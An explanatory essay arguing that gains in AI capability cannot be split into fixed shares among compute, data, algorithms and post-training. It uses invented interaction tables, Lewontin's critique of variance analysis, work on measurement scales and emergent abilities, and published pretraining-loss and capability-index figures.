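# Why the causes of AI capability gains cannot be given fixed shares

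## What it means to divide a capability gain among causes

A capability gain is the difference in measured performance between an older AI model and a newer one. Developers usually change several things between the two: they use more computing power for training, gather better data, redesign the model, and train it further at the end. Researchers disagree about how much of the gain came from each change. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues credited mostly computing power in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Patel and Han credited data over model design in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, credited algorithms in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026).

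Some of this conflict is only apparent. The three looked at different years and models, and "algorithms" can cover different things. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, has warned that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. But sorting out these differences would not end the dispute, because when causes depend on one another, even a complete set of experiments can leave their shares undetermined.

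### The basic terms

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining they feed it a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the model, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The result is a base model. The usual measure of a base model is its pretraining loss: how badly it predicts text that the developers held back from training. Suppose the held-back text has T tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gave the first correct token a probability of p₁, the second p₂, and so on. Then

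loss = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. This loss is also called log-perplexity.

Loss depends on the text as well as the model, so a fair comparison must use the same text for every model. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models on a single held-out set taken from its own code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR.

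Post-training is everything that happens after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a reward. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Pretraining loss does not depend on post-training, so researchers need a benchmark to see what post-training did. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

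Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Patel and Han's largest experimental runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, while frontier developers use more than a million times as much.

Two more terms describe ways of measuring a single cause. An ablation removes one component from a finished recipe and measures how much performance drops. A compute-equivalent gain translates an improvement into computing power. Let f_old(C) be the performance that the old method reaches with C FLOP of training compute, and f_new(C) the performance of the new method with the same compute. The compute-equivalent gain at C is the factor k for which

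f_old(k × C) = f_new(C)

The factor k is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Ho and colleagues recount an early measurement of this kind by Hernandez and Brown, who re-implemented a series of image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, eventually took 44 times less compute than AlexNet had needed. Researchers often multiply a model's real training compute by k and call the product its "effective compute." But k can vary with C. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical algorithm for which k is 2 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 at about 10²⁵.

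### Most of the models in the comparison do not exist

A claim that better data produced 30 percent of a gain has to rest on a comparison between models with and without that data. The comparison could be between the new model and a version of it retrained on the old data, or between the old model and a version of it with the new data added. Either comparison probably requires a model that nobody trained.

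If each cause is either present or absent, n causes make 2ⁿ such models. Three causes give 8, and ten separate tweaks to a training recipe give 1,024. Only the old model and the new one can be relied on to exist, with perhaps a few steps in between. For example, Epoch AI points out that records of existing models cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4, its 2023 model, tenfold with the techniques of the time. In a summary of the 2024 study, Epoch AI also concedes that compute and algorithms grew together over the period, which makes it hard to tell their contributions apart.

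One remedy is to build the missing combinations. Ho and colleagues describe an example from outside machine learning, the "time leap" test that Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran on SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Both the solvers and the computers running them had improved greatly over twenty years. The team ran solvers from 2019 on twenty-year-old hardware and solvers from the early 2000s on modern machines. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems. Similarly, Andrej Karpathy took a 1989 neural network that read handwritten digits, kept it at its original size, trained it with modern techniques, and cut its error rate by 60 percent.

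These were small programs. For large language models, Ho and colleagues instead fitted an equation to 231 existing models. In the equation, loss falls as a model gets more parameters and more data, and each passing year makes both count for more by a constant factor. The fitted equation gives a loss for any combination of parameters, data and year, including a 2023-sized model built with 2012 methods. But that number comes from the form of the equation, and no such model exists to check it against. The researchers tried around 90 versions of the equation, some of which let the benefit of scale change over time. These predicted the losses of models held out for testing about as well as the preferred version did, but versions that fit existing models equally well can still give different losses for models nobody trained.

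### Interaction, and eight invented models

Suppose, then, that money is no object and every missing model exists. Write v for a model's score. Then v(A) is the score of the old model with change A alone, v(AB) is the score with both changes, and v(neither) is the old model's own score. The interaction of A and B is the part of their joint gain that remains after subtracting the gain from each one separately:

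I = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

If I is zero, A adds the same gain whether or not B is present. If I is positive, each change adds more when the other is present. If I is negative, each adds less, as when two filters remove the same junk from the training data.

In an invented example, an old model scores 10 percent on a benchmark. Its developer increases scale (S), improves the data (D) and adds post-training (P), and the new model scores 80 percent. The developer also trains every version that has only one or two of these changes.

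| Changes made to the old model | Benchmark score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| S | 30 |
| D | 16 |
| P | 12 |
| S and D | 45 |
| S and P | 50 |
| D and P | 22 |
| S, D and P | 80 |

In this table, post-training barely improves the small old model but greatly improves the large one. That pattern is at least realistic, since Epoch AI suggests that some post-training methods would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, released in 2019, but became very important at the scale of GPT-4.

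The new model scores 70 points more than the old one. One way to divide this gain is to add each change to the old model by itself. Scale then adds 20 points, data 6 and post-training 2, for a total of 28. Another way is to remove each change from the new model by itself, as in an ablation. Without scale the score drops from 80 to 22, a loss of 58. Without the better data it drops to 50, a loss of 30, and without post-training to 45, a loss of 35. These losses total 123 points, which is more than the new model's full score of 80.

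Both calculations are correct. The interaction of scale and data is 45 − 30 − 16 + 10 = 9 points. For scale and post-training it is 18, and for data and post-training it is 4. A further 11 points appear only when all three changes are present. Adding these interactions to the separate gains gives the whole gain, 28 + 9 + 18 + 4 + 11 = 70. The first method leaves out all 42 points of interaction. The second counts them more than once, because removing either change in a pair also removes the pair's interaction. Its total therefore includes each pair's interaction twice and the 11 points three times, which gives 28 + (2 × 31) + (3 × 11) = 123.

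With two causes, adding each one alone to the baseline and summing the gains gives the true gain minus the interaction, I. Removing each one alone from the full system and summing the losses gives the true gain plus I. The two totals agree only when I is zero.

The first method measures how much a single change would improve the old model, and the second measures how much the new model would lose without a single ingredient. Both are sensible, but their results can't simply be added up, because each result assumes that the other ingredients stay as they are. Removing scale from the new model lowers its score by 58 points, and removing data lowers it by 30. Removing both leaves only post-training and lowers the score from 80 to 12, a drop of 68 points, not the sum of 88.

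Rescaling each set of answers to 100 percent does not remove the mismatch. Post-training then gets 7 percent of the credit on the first method and 28 percent on the second. Data also ranks above post-training when the developer adds changes to the old model, but below it when the developer removes them from the new one. This reversal can happen only with three or more causes. With two, the cause that produces the larger gain on its own must also produce the larger loss when removed, so the tie between solvers and hardware in the time-leap test holds on either method.

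The scores in the table provide no basis for assigning the 18-point interaction between scale and post-training to either one. Scale adds 20 points to the old model and 38 to the old model with post-training, so post-training makes scale worth 18 points more. Post-training adds 2 points to the old model and 20 to the scaled-up one, so scale also makes post-training worth 18 points more. The two differences are equal because the formula for I is symmetrical in A and B.

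### Effects of a change and shares of the past

This leaves two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what effect changing a cause now would have. It has a definite answer once the starting model and the change are specified, and comparing two models is enough to find it. Scale adds 20 points to the old model, 29 if the model already has the better data, 38 if it already has post-training, and 58 if it has both. These four numbers are consistent because each applies to a different starting model.

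The other question is what share of a past gain to assign to a cause. Answering it requires reducing the four numbers to one, and doing the same for data and post-training, so that the results add up to 70, but the table contains no rule for doing this.

A current dispute shows why the choice of question matters. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI itself caused 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in AI research at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that extra compute brings AI's share below 50 percent, and Tadepalli thinks this supports regulations that restrict research compute.

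Software progress depends on labor and compute together, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and compute is of little use without ideas to test. Tadepalli represents this with an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. A regulator could use that equation directly. If it is right, halving research compute while labor stays the same multiplies the rate of progress by 0.5^0.45, or about 0.73, a slowdown of 27 percent. The slowdown is the same whether AI is credited with 80 percent or 40 percent of last year's acceleration. The regulator may well doubt the equation, but settling AI's share would not remove that doubt.

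### Lewontin's argument

Geneticists had this argument half a century ago, over how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from environment. The biologist Richard Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006) is the classic statement of the problem, and it applies to AI models with little change.

Lewontin first sets aside causal questions that can have a clear answer. A geneticist may ask whether a patient's disorder comes from a single rare gene or from the ordinary mix of genes and environment, and in principle the evidence can distinguish these alternatives. But everyone's height comes from genes at work in an environment, so nobody can sort people into those whose genes made them tall and those whose environment did. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can count the bricks each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar while the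 other lays the bricks, we can't work out how much of the wall each man built by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. In the invented example, scale and post-training are much like brick and mortar.

The standard way around this was to change the subject from height to differences in height. Analysis of variance splits an individual's deviation from the population average into parts:

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

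Here Y is the individual's measurement and μ is the population mean. G is the average for everyone with the same genes, E is the average for everyone in the same environment, GE is the interaction, and e is random error. Averaging these parts over a population leads to statements such as "genes account for 60 percent of the variance." Lewontin objects that the percentages depend on which genes and environments are common in that population. They describe the population at one time and place, and can badly misrepresent how the causes work.

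For example, the four invented models without the better data score 10 (neither scale nor post-training), 30 (scale), 12 (post-training) and 50 (both). Suppose a survey covers many such models, and half of the small ones and half of the large ones have post-training. If nine in ten of the surveyed models are small, post-training accounts for about 4 percent of the variance in scores. If nine in ten are large, it accounts for about 50 percent, even though post-training has the same effect on any given model in both surveys.

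A cause's share of the variance also can't be used to predict how much variance would disappear if that cause stopped varying. In the survey of mostly small models, the variance is about 87. If every small model were replaced with a large one, scale would account for none of the differences, but the variance would rise to 100, because the large models are the ones that post-training makes different from each other. Lewontin makes the same point about holding an environment fixed. For the same reason, a high share for genes does not mean that treatment is hopeless. Even if genes account for all of a trait's variance (a heritability of 1.0), a simple change in the environment could still transform the trait. Lewontin notes that otherwise nobody could ever cure an inborn error of metabolism.

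Lewontin wants geneticists to study the norm of reaction, a table that gives the resulting trait for each combination of genes and environment. The table of eight models is the same kind of table. It shows what each change does against each background, and it stays the same no matter how many models of each type exist.

Lewontin allows that analysis of variance can reveal how the causes work in one case, when their effects simply add. Every genotype then gains the same amount from a better environment, so the gap between two genotypes is the same in all environments. The percentages of variance still depend on how common each genotype and environment is, but each cause has the same effect in every setting. Every interaction is then zero, and both ways of counting give the true gain. When effects do not add exactly, Lewontin argues, treating them as additive is a good approximation only close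 to the point where it is made. That seems right for AI too. Additive shares may do little harm when two successive versions of a model differ slightly, but they are much harder to defend across several years and a large increase in compute. Finding little interaction in the existing data does not justify them either, because a narrow range of conditions tends to hide interactions that appear over a wider one. When Dobzhansky and Spassky raised fruit-fly larvae of known genotypes at three temperatures, many of the survival curves crossed, so the genotype that survived better at one temperature survived worse at another.

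Measuring the strength of a cause can still be useful. Northcott, writing more than thirty years after Lewontin, extended the criticism of analysis of variance and also proposed a replacement for it. Lewontin's argument rules out the idea that interacting causes have fixed shares that a better statistical method could find.

AI researchers have an advantage over geneticists who study humans. The geneticists cannot raise the same genotype in several environments, but a developer can train the same recipe at several scales and on several data sets, and the main obstacle is cost. A developer who paid for all these runs would know what every change does in every setting, but would still have to choose a rule for dividing the 42 points that no change produced on its own.

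## How the unit of measurement creates or hides interactions

The 42 points of interaction in the invented example are percentage points on a benchmark, and the same eight models would give a different figure in another unit. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with a 100-kilometre drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h and going from 60 to 70 km/h both add 10 km/h, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second only about 14. So the effect of pressing the accelerator a little harder may be independent of the starting speed if we measure it in km/h, but depend heavily on the starting speed if we measure it in minutes saved.

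Whether two improvements interact can depend on whether compute is measured in raw or log units. Suppose one improvement makes each FLOP of training compute worth 3 of the old ones, another makes it worth 4, and together they make it worth 12. For a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, the first improvement is like adding 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the second is like adding 3 × 10²⁰, and the pair is like adding 11 × 10²⁰. In raw compute, the pair adds 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP more than the two improvements do separately, and that excess is the interaction. In log compute there is no interaction, because log 3 + log 4 = log 12. Anyone who multiplies compute-equivalent gains together assumes that the causes add in log compute.

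Benchmark scores can be expressed in at least three plausible units, and *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives a formula for the interaction in each. The four invented models without post-training score 10 percent (the old model), 30 percent (scale alone), 16 percent (data alone) and 45 percent (both).

- In percentage points, the interaction is 9, as before, so the changes reinforce each other.
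- In ratios, scale multiplies the score by 3 and data multiplies it by 1.6. Independent changes would give 48 percent, and the real score is 45, so the changes slightly overlap.
- In odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), scale multiplies the old model's odds by 3.86 and data by 1.71. Independent changes would multiply them by 6.6, and the real factor is 7.4, so the changes slightly reinforce each other.

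Some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable. The epidemiology guide *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. If the baseline is a and the factors separately raise it by x and y, an additive model predicts a + x + y for the two together, while a multiplicative model predicts a + x + y + xy/a. These are equal only if x or y is zero.

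### The eight models in log-odds

Percent scores have a further problem, which is that they run out of room. A model that goes from 98 to 99 percent has halved its errors, while one that goes from 50 to 51 has barely changed, yet both gain one point. A common remedy is to use the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction. The formula stretches the scale near 0 and 100, so the step from 98 to 99 becomes about 18 times as large as the step from 50 to 51. The table shows what happens to the invented example, with percentages of the total gain in brackets.

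| | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 70 | 3.58 |
| Sum of gains, each change added alone | 28 (40%) | 2.09 (58%) |
| Sum of losses, each change removed alone | 123 (176%) | 5.63 (157%) |
| Interaction of scale and data | 9 (13%) | 0.11 (3%) |
| Interaction of scale and post-training | 18 (26%) | 0.64 (18%) |
| Interaction of data and post-training | 4 (6%) | 0.19 (5%) |
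| Extra gain when all three are present | 11 (16%) | 0.55 (15%) |

The two ways of counting give more similar results, and the part of the gain that no single change produces on its own falls from 60 percent to 42 percent. About half of that drop comes from the interaction between scale and data, which nearly disappears. So some of the interaction in the original table came from the compression of low scores. But much of it remains, which raises the question of whether a better unit would remove the rest.

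### Interactions that no change of unit can remove

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) showed that an interaction found in memory research can depend on how memory is measured. Psychologists would measure how often people recalled something after a short and a long delay, under two conditions. If recall fell further in one condition, they would conclude that forgetting was faster there. Loftus pointed out that recall matters only as a sign of something else, such as the quality of the information in memory, and that nobody knew the curve connecting the two. With one plausible curve, the interaction between delay and condition remains. With another it disappears, and with a third it reverses, so that forgetting is faster in the other condition.

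All of these curves are monotone, so they change the spacing between scores but keep their order. Only a pattern that depends on order alone can survive every such rescaling. The clear case is a crossover, in which a change raises the score in one setting and lowers it in another. Rescaling can make a gain arbitrarily small, but it can't turn a gain into a loss. Most interactions that scientists report are weaker than this. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant interactions between pairs of factors in the 2008 volume of a psychology journal, and could classify only four as clear crossovers.

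In borderline cases, a change has no effect in one setting and some effect in another. In theory, no rescaling can remove these interactions, because a difference of zero stays zero on any scale. In practice, a test that is far too hard will hide small differences, so a zero at the bottom of the scale is weak evidence that the change had no effect. If post-training seems to do nothing for a tiny model that scores no better than guessing, the benchmark may be unable to detect any effect.

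In the invented example, every change raises the score in every setting, so any pair of changes, taken by itself against a fixed background, has a removable interaction. But no unit makes the whole table additive. Suppose one did, so that data always added d and post-training always added p. Among the small models, data alone scores 16 and post-training alone scores 12, so d must be larger than p. Among the large models, scale with data scores 45 and scale with post-training scores 50, so p must be larger than d, which is a contradiction. The cause is a crossover, in which replacing post-training with better data raises the small model's score but lowers the large model's.

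Without a crossover, knowing the general shape of the curve often does not help. Loftus notes that knowing a curve is S-shaped helps no more than knowing only that it is monotone, because part of an S-shaped curve bends upward and part bends downward. Log-odds assumes one particular S-shaped curve, which is a reasonable convention for percent scores, but an interaction that disappears in log-odds could well reappear under a slightly different S-shaped curve.

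### All-or-nothing scoring and apparent jumps

A scoring rule can also turn steady progress into what looks like a sudden jump. In the early 2020s researchers reported "emergent abilities," which small language models seemed to lack entirely and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rules were responsible. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and a single wrong token earns a score of zero. If the tokens are independent, then

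accuracy ≈ p^L

Scoring whole answers also creates interactions. Suppose two changes each raise the per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.7, and together raise it to 0.9. Per token, the gains add. But accuracy on a five-token answer is 3.1 percent with neither change, 16.8 percent with either one, and 59.0 percent with both, so the interaction is more than 28 points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which the benchmark reports 1 if a hidden score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. If neither change is enough to pass the threshold alone but both together are, the results are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The whole gain is then interaction, even though the changes had additive effects on the hidden score.

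Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on arithmetic problems with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and full credit for ranking the correct option first.

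Later work has narrowed this claim. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two exam-style benchmarks improved abruptly once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when measured by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent from four models of increasing size would fall below their cutoff for a jump.

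The most direct evidence comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which followed small models of five sizes through training, with ten random seeds (starting points) for each size. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero and then rose sharply. The timing of the jump varied by seed, and some of the smaller models never made it. The researchers then took the model from just before the jump and gave it the attention patterns from just after. These patterns control which earlier tokens the model draws on. Copying them recovered most of the improvement, so the jump reflected a change inside the model.

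*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. That seems right, and the two sides conflict less than it may appear. Baherwani and colleagues looked at single prompts, whereas a benchmark averages over many questions, and many sudden jumps at different times can average out to a smooth curve. But even a genuine jump does not settle how to divide up a gain, because it is a large step in one direction, and a change of unit can shrink it unless there is also a crossover.

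### Patel and Han's grid of recipes and data

Patel and Han's experiment, published in September 2026, is a real counterpart to the invented table. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe and one public text dataset. The first recipe is GPT-2's, and the last is from OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, was filtered from a far larger scrape of the web using much more sophisticated methods.

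They trained combinations of recipe and text at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, choosing the best model size for each combination and budget. They compared the models on *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard set of ten multiple-choice tests for language models. They didn't use pretraining loss because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data. The OLMES questions have between two and five options, so guessing scores about 33 percent on average.

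At 10¹⁹ FLOP, Patel and Han found that six years of better data were worth a factor of 12.0 in compute and six years of better recipes a factor of 3.7. They also trained all 49 pairs of recipe and text at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted an additive model to the scores:

score = mean + recipe effect + data effect

This explained 88 percent of the variance (an R² of 0.88). They concluded that the gains from recipes and data are mostly independent.

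But another of their results points the other way. If the two gains were independent in log compute, the 2025 recipe on the 2025 data should beat the 2019 recipe on the 2019 data by a factor of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. Patel and Han measured that joint gain directly at 1.57x a year, which compounds to about 15x over six years, only about a third of the expected factor.

What this means depends on what they held fixed. Their account of the calculation does not specify which text they used to compare recipes, or which recipe they used to compare texts. If they used 2019 text and a 2019 recipe, the gains from recipes and data overlap, and once a developer has the new data, the new recipe adds only a factor of 15/12, or 1.25. If they used 2025 text and a 2025 recipe, the same numbers imply that recipes and data reinforce each other, and the new recipe gives a factor of 1.25 on the old data. If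 they used text from one year and a recipe from the other, the two factors could be successive steps from the old recipe and data to the new ones. The factors should then multiply to exactly 15 when measured at the same score, so the gap would have to come from error or from comparing at different scores.

Noise probably accounts for part of the gap. Patel and Han's error bars for the joint gain run from 11x to 20x, while the low ends of the two separate ranges multiply to about 26x. But these ranges cover only one standard deviation, and the researchers expect the real uncertainty about recipes to be larger because they tuned few of the training settings. Their method may also inflate the multipliers, because they look for the smallest budget at which the new recipe or data reaches the old score, which favors lucky runs when the curve is noisy. Any inflation would count twice in the product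 of the separate gains and once in the joint gain, but each multiplier would have to be inflated about threefold to explain the whole gap. Two of the multipliers, for the recipe of the 2022 model GPT-NeoX and for a text collection called the Pile, are extrapolated, but they belong to intermediate years and should not affect the comparison between 2019 and 2025.

A single result can be hard to interpret, as GPT-NeoX shows. Its recipe did better than GPT-2's at the four smaller budgets and worse at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Taken at face value, this is an interaction between recipe and compute that no change of unit could remove, because the ranking of the recipes reverses. Patel and Han suspect that the reversal comes from noise in OLMES, partly because GPT-NeoX's recipe still had the lower pretraining loss on another text collection.

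### When gains can add in both units

Patel and Han's two results use different units: the additive model is in OLMES points, and the multipliers are in compute. Gains can add exactly in both only under a special condition. Let x be the log of the compute factor from better data and y the log of the factor from a better recipe. If the factors multiply, the score depends only on the sum x + y, through some curve h. If the gains also add in points, then

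f(x) + g(y) = h(x + y)

for some functions f and g. Now improve the data by a fixed step. By the left side, the score rises by the same number of points whatever the recipe. By the right side, a better recipe means that the step starts further along the curve h. So h must rise by the same amount for the same step wherever the step starts, which makes it a straight line. Mathematicians know this as Pexider's equation, and Polyanin (2004), in *Pexider's Equation*, gives the solution, in which all three functions are linear. In other words, the benchmark score must be linear in log compute.

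Suppose a benchmark score is 35 percent at some level of compute, 40 percent with ten times as much, and 55 percent with a hundred times as much. Two changes, each equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, add 5 points each separately but 20 points together. Measured in log compute, the changes do not interact. Measured in points, they have an interaction of 10, because together they add 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects. If the scores had been 35, 45 and 55 percent, there would be no interaction in either unit.

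A percent score can't stay linear in log compute indefinitely, because it has to level off before 100. On OLMES it also has to rise from a floor of about 33 percent, the score from guessing. A straight line may be a fair approximation over a limited range, and Patel and Han's models, which are all small, may lie in such a range. But in that case the joint gain should have been close to 44x, provided that the separate multipliers hold across the grid. Converting the scores to log-odds would not straighten the curve near the floor unless researchers first corrected for guessing, because log-odds stretches scores near 0 and these start near 33.

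### Why a high R² does not establish additivity

An R² of 0.88 can occur even when interactions are large. The same kind of additive regression on the eight invented models gives an R² of 0.89, although 60 percent of the gain in that table comes from interactions. The regression assigns 36.25 points to scale, 15.25 to data and 15.75 to post-training. The last number is the average of post-training's four effects, which are 2, 6, 20 and 35 points. The regression also predicts a score of −0.5 percent for the old model and about 67 percent for the new one, which actually scores 80 percent.

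An additive regression has an R² of two thirds even in the threshold example, where neither change achieves anything alone and the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Each change has a positive average effect because the average includes the one case in which both are present, so the regression counts much of the interaction as separate effects. R² measures how much of the variation across the whole table an additive formula can reproduce, but the gain from the oldest pair to the newest depends on the corners of the table, where the formula may fit worst.

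The remaining 12 percent in Patel and Han's grid is just as hard to interpret. They trained each of the 49 pairs with only one seed, so their regression cannot separate interaction from luck. The regression also has 13 adjustable numbers, enough to reach an R² of about 0.25 on average if the scores were pure noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, one of the ten OLMES tests, varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 saved versions from training. Averaging the ten tests should reduce this variation. They also found that benchmarks with more variation between late saved versions tend to have more variation between seeds, so Patel and Han could roughly estimate the noise without training any new models.

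A better test for this kind of grid, which Loftus describes as double cancellation, has existed since the 1960s. It uses only the order of the scores. For example, with three recipes (1, 2 and 3) and three texts (A, B and C), suppose recipe 3 on text B beats recipe 2 on text C, and recipe 2 on text A beats recipe 1 on text B. If recipes and texts add in any unit, then recipe 3 on text A must beat recipe 1 on text C, because recipe 2 and text B appear on both sides and cancel. A reliable violation would mean no rescaling can make the grid additive. A seven-by-seven grid allows 1,225 of these tests. With one seed per pair, some would probably fail by chance, so the grid would need repeated runs before a failure could count as reliable.

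## Why the shares change with the benchmark and the capability level

Unlike a change of unit, a change of benchmark can reverse the order of the scores. OpenAI and Anthropic provided a clear example in late 2026, when they published their models' pretraining losses.

### Loss and index for the same models

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a predictor on a very large amount of text, and that other methods mostly put that intelligence to use. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress and base safety limits on it. Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it doesn't account for reinforcement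 learning.

*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), an AI-written Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists the losses below and scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The last column gives Epoch AI's own scores for the same models, with 90 percent confidence intervals.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
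|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 (fixed by definition) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |

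Each company measures loss on its own code, so a Claude model's loss cannot be compared with a GPT model's.

Between GPT-4o and o3, pretraining loss fell by about 0.002 while Anthropic's index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 below GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. At that ratio, a fall of 0.002 would account for about 0.7 points, or 3 percent of the gain, and the other 97 percent would come from whatever OpenAI did after pretraining. Epoch AI's scores give nearly the same split. The estimate is rough, because GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o may also differ in their post-training, and the losses are rounded. But even if the true fall in loss were twice as large, pretraining would account for only about 6 percent of the gain.

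Anyone who measures progress by loss will reach a different conclusion, because post-training's share of any improvement in loss is zero by definition. By this measure, there was almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3.

The two measures also rank models differently. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3, yet it scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's index and 9 points lower on Epoch AI's, where the confidence intervals do not overlap. Rescaling either measure cannot remove this difference, because the order itself is reversed. The Sonnet models are a milder case. Epoch AI's interval for Claude 3.6 Sonnet includes 130, so the first increase might be noise, but the increase to 3.7 Sonnet is too large to be noise.

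### Credit for reasoning

Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. That is probably right, but o1 and o3, unlike GPT-4o, also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which uses more compute per answer. Pretraining loss cannot reflect this, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that such reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

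So the 22 points have at least two sources after pretraining: the training that taught the model to reason at length, and the compute it uses to reason. These surely interact, since a model that has learned to reason at length gains little from that skill if it must answer at once, and extra time is of limited use without the training. An index score for a reasoning model therefore depends on how much compute the model is allowed for answering, and changing that amount would change the share of the gain that appears to come from post-training. The release record is little help in separating the two sources. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that heavier reinforcement learning, greater use of compute for answering and visible reasoning all arrived within the same few months.

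### When did progress speed up?

The date when progress appears to speed up also depends on the measure. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. The break in the capability index comes about seventeen months earlier. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

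Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes from the flat stretch of the loss curve that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. It notes the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. This may be broadly correct, but a flat loss curve is weaker evidence for it than it looks.

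One reason is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 5 percent fewer tokens. A model that predicts the text equally well would then have a loss about 5 percent higher, because the loss is the same total divided by fewer tokens. GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 would become 0.96, so a later model at 0.904 would be a real improvement, even though the chart would show almost no change from 0.91. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this.

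A second reason is that the chart plots loss against date. A developer that learns to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute has made a large advance in pretraining, but its losses will barely change if it uses the savings to build cheaper models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot with training FLOP in place of dates, which would settle the question.

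The philosopher Toby Ord raised a further worry, that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, because OpenAI tests on code and newer models train with more emphasis on code. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov calculated the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), correcting for differences in tokenizers and using text from after all the models' training. Losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text agreed closely, so at least for these models the choice of text mattered little.

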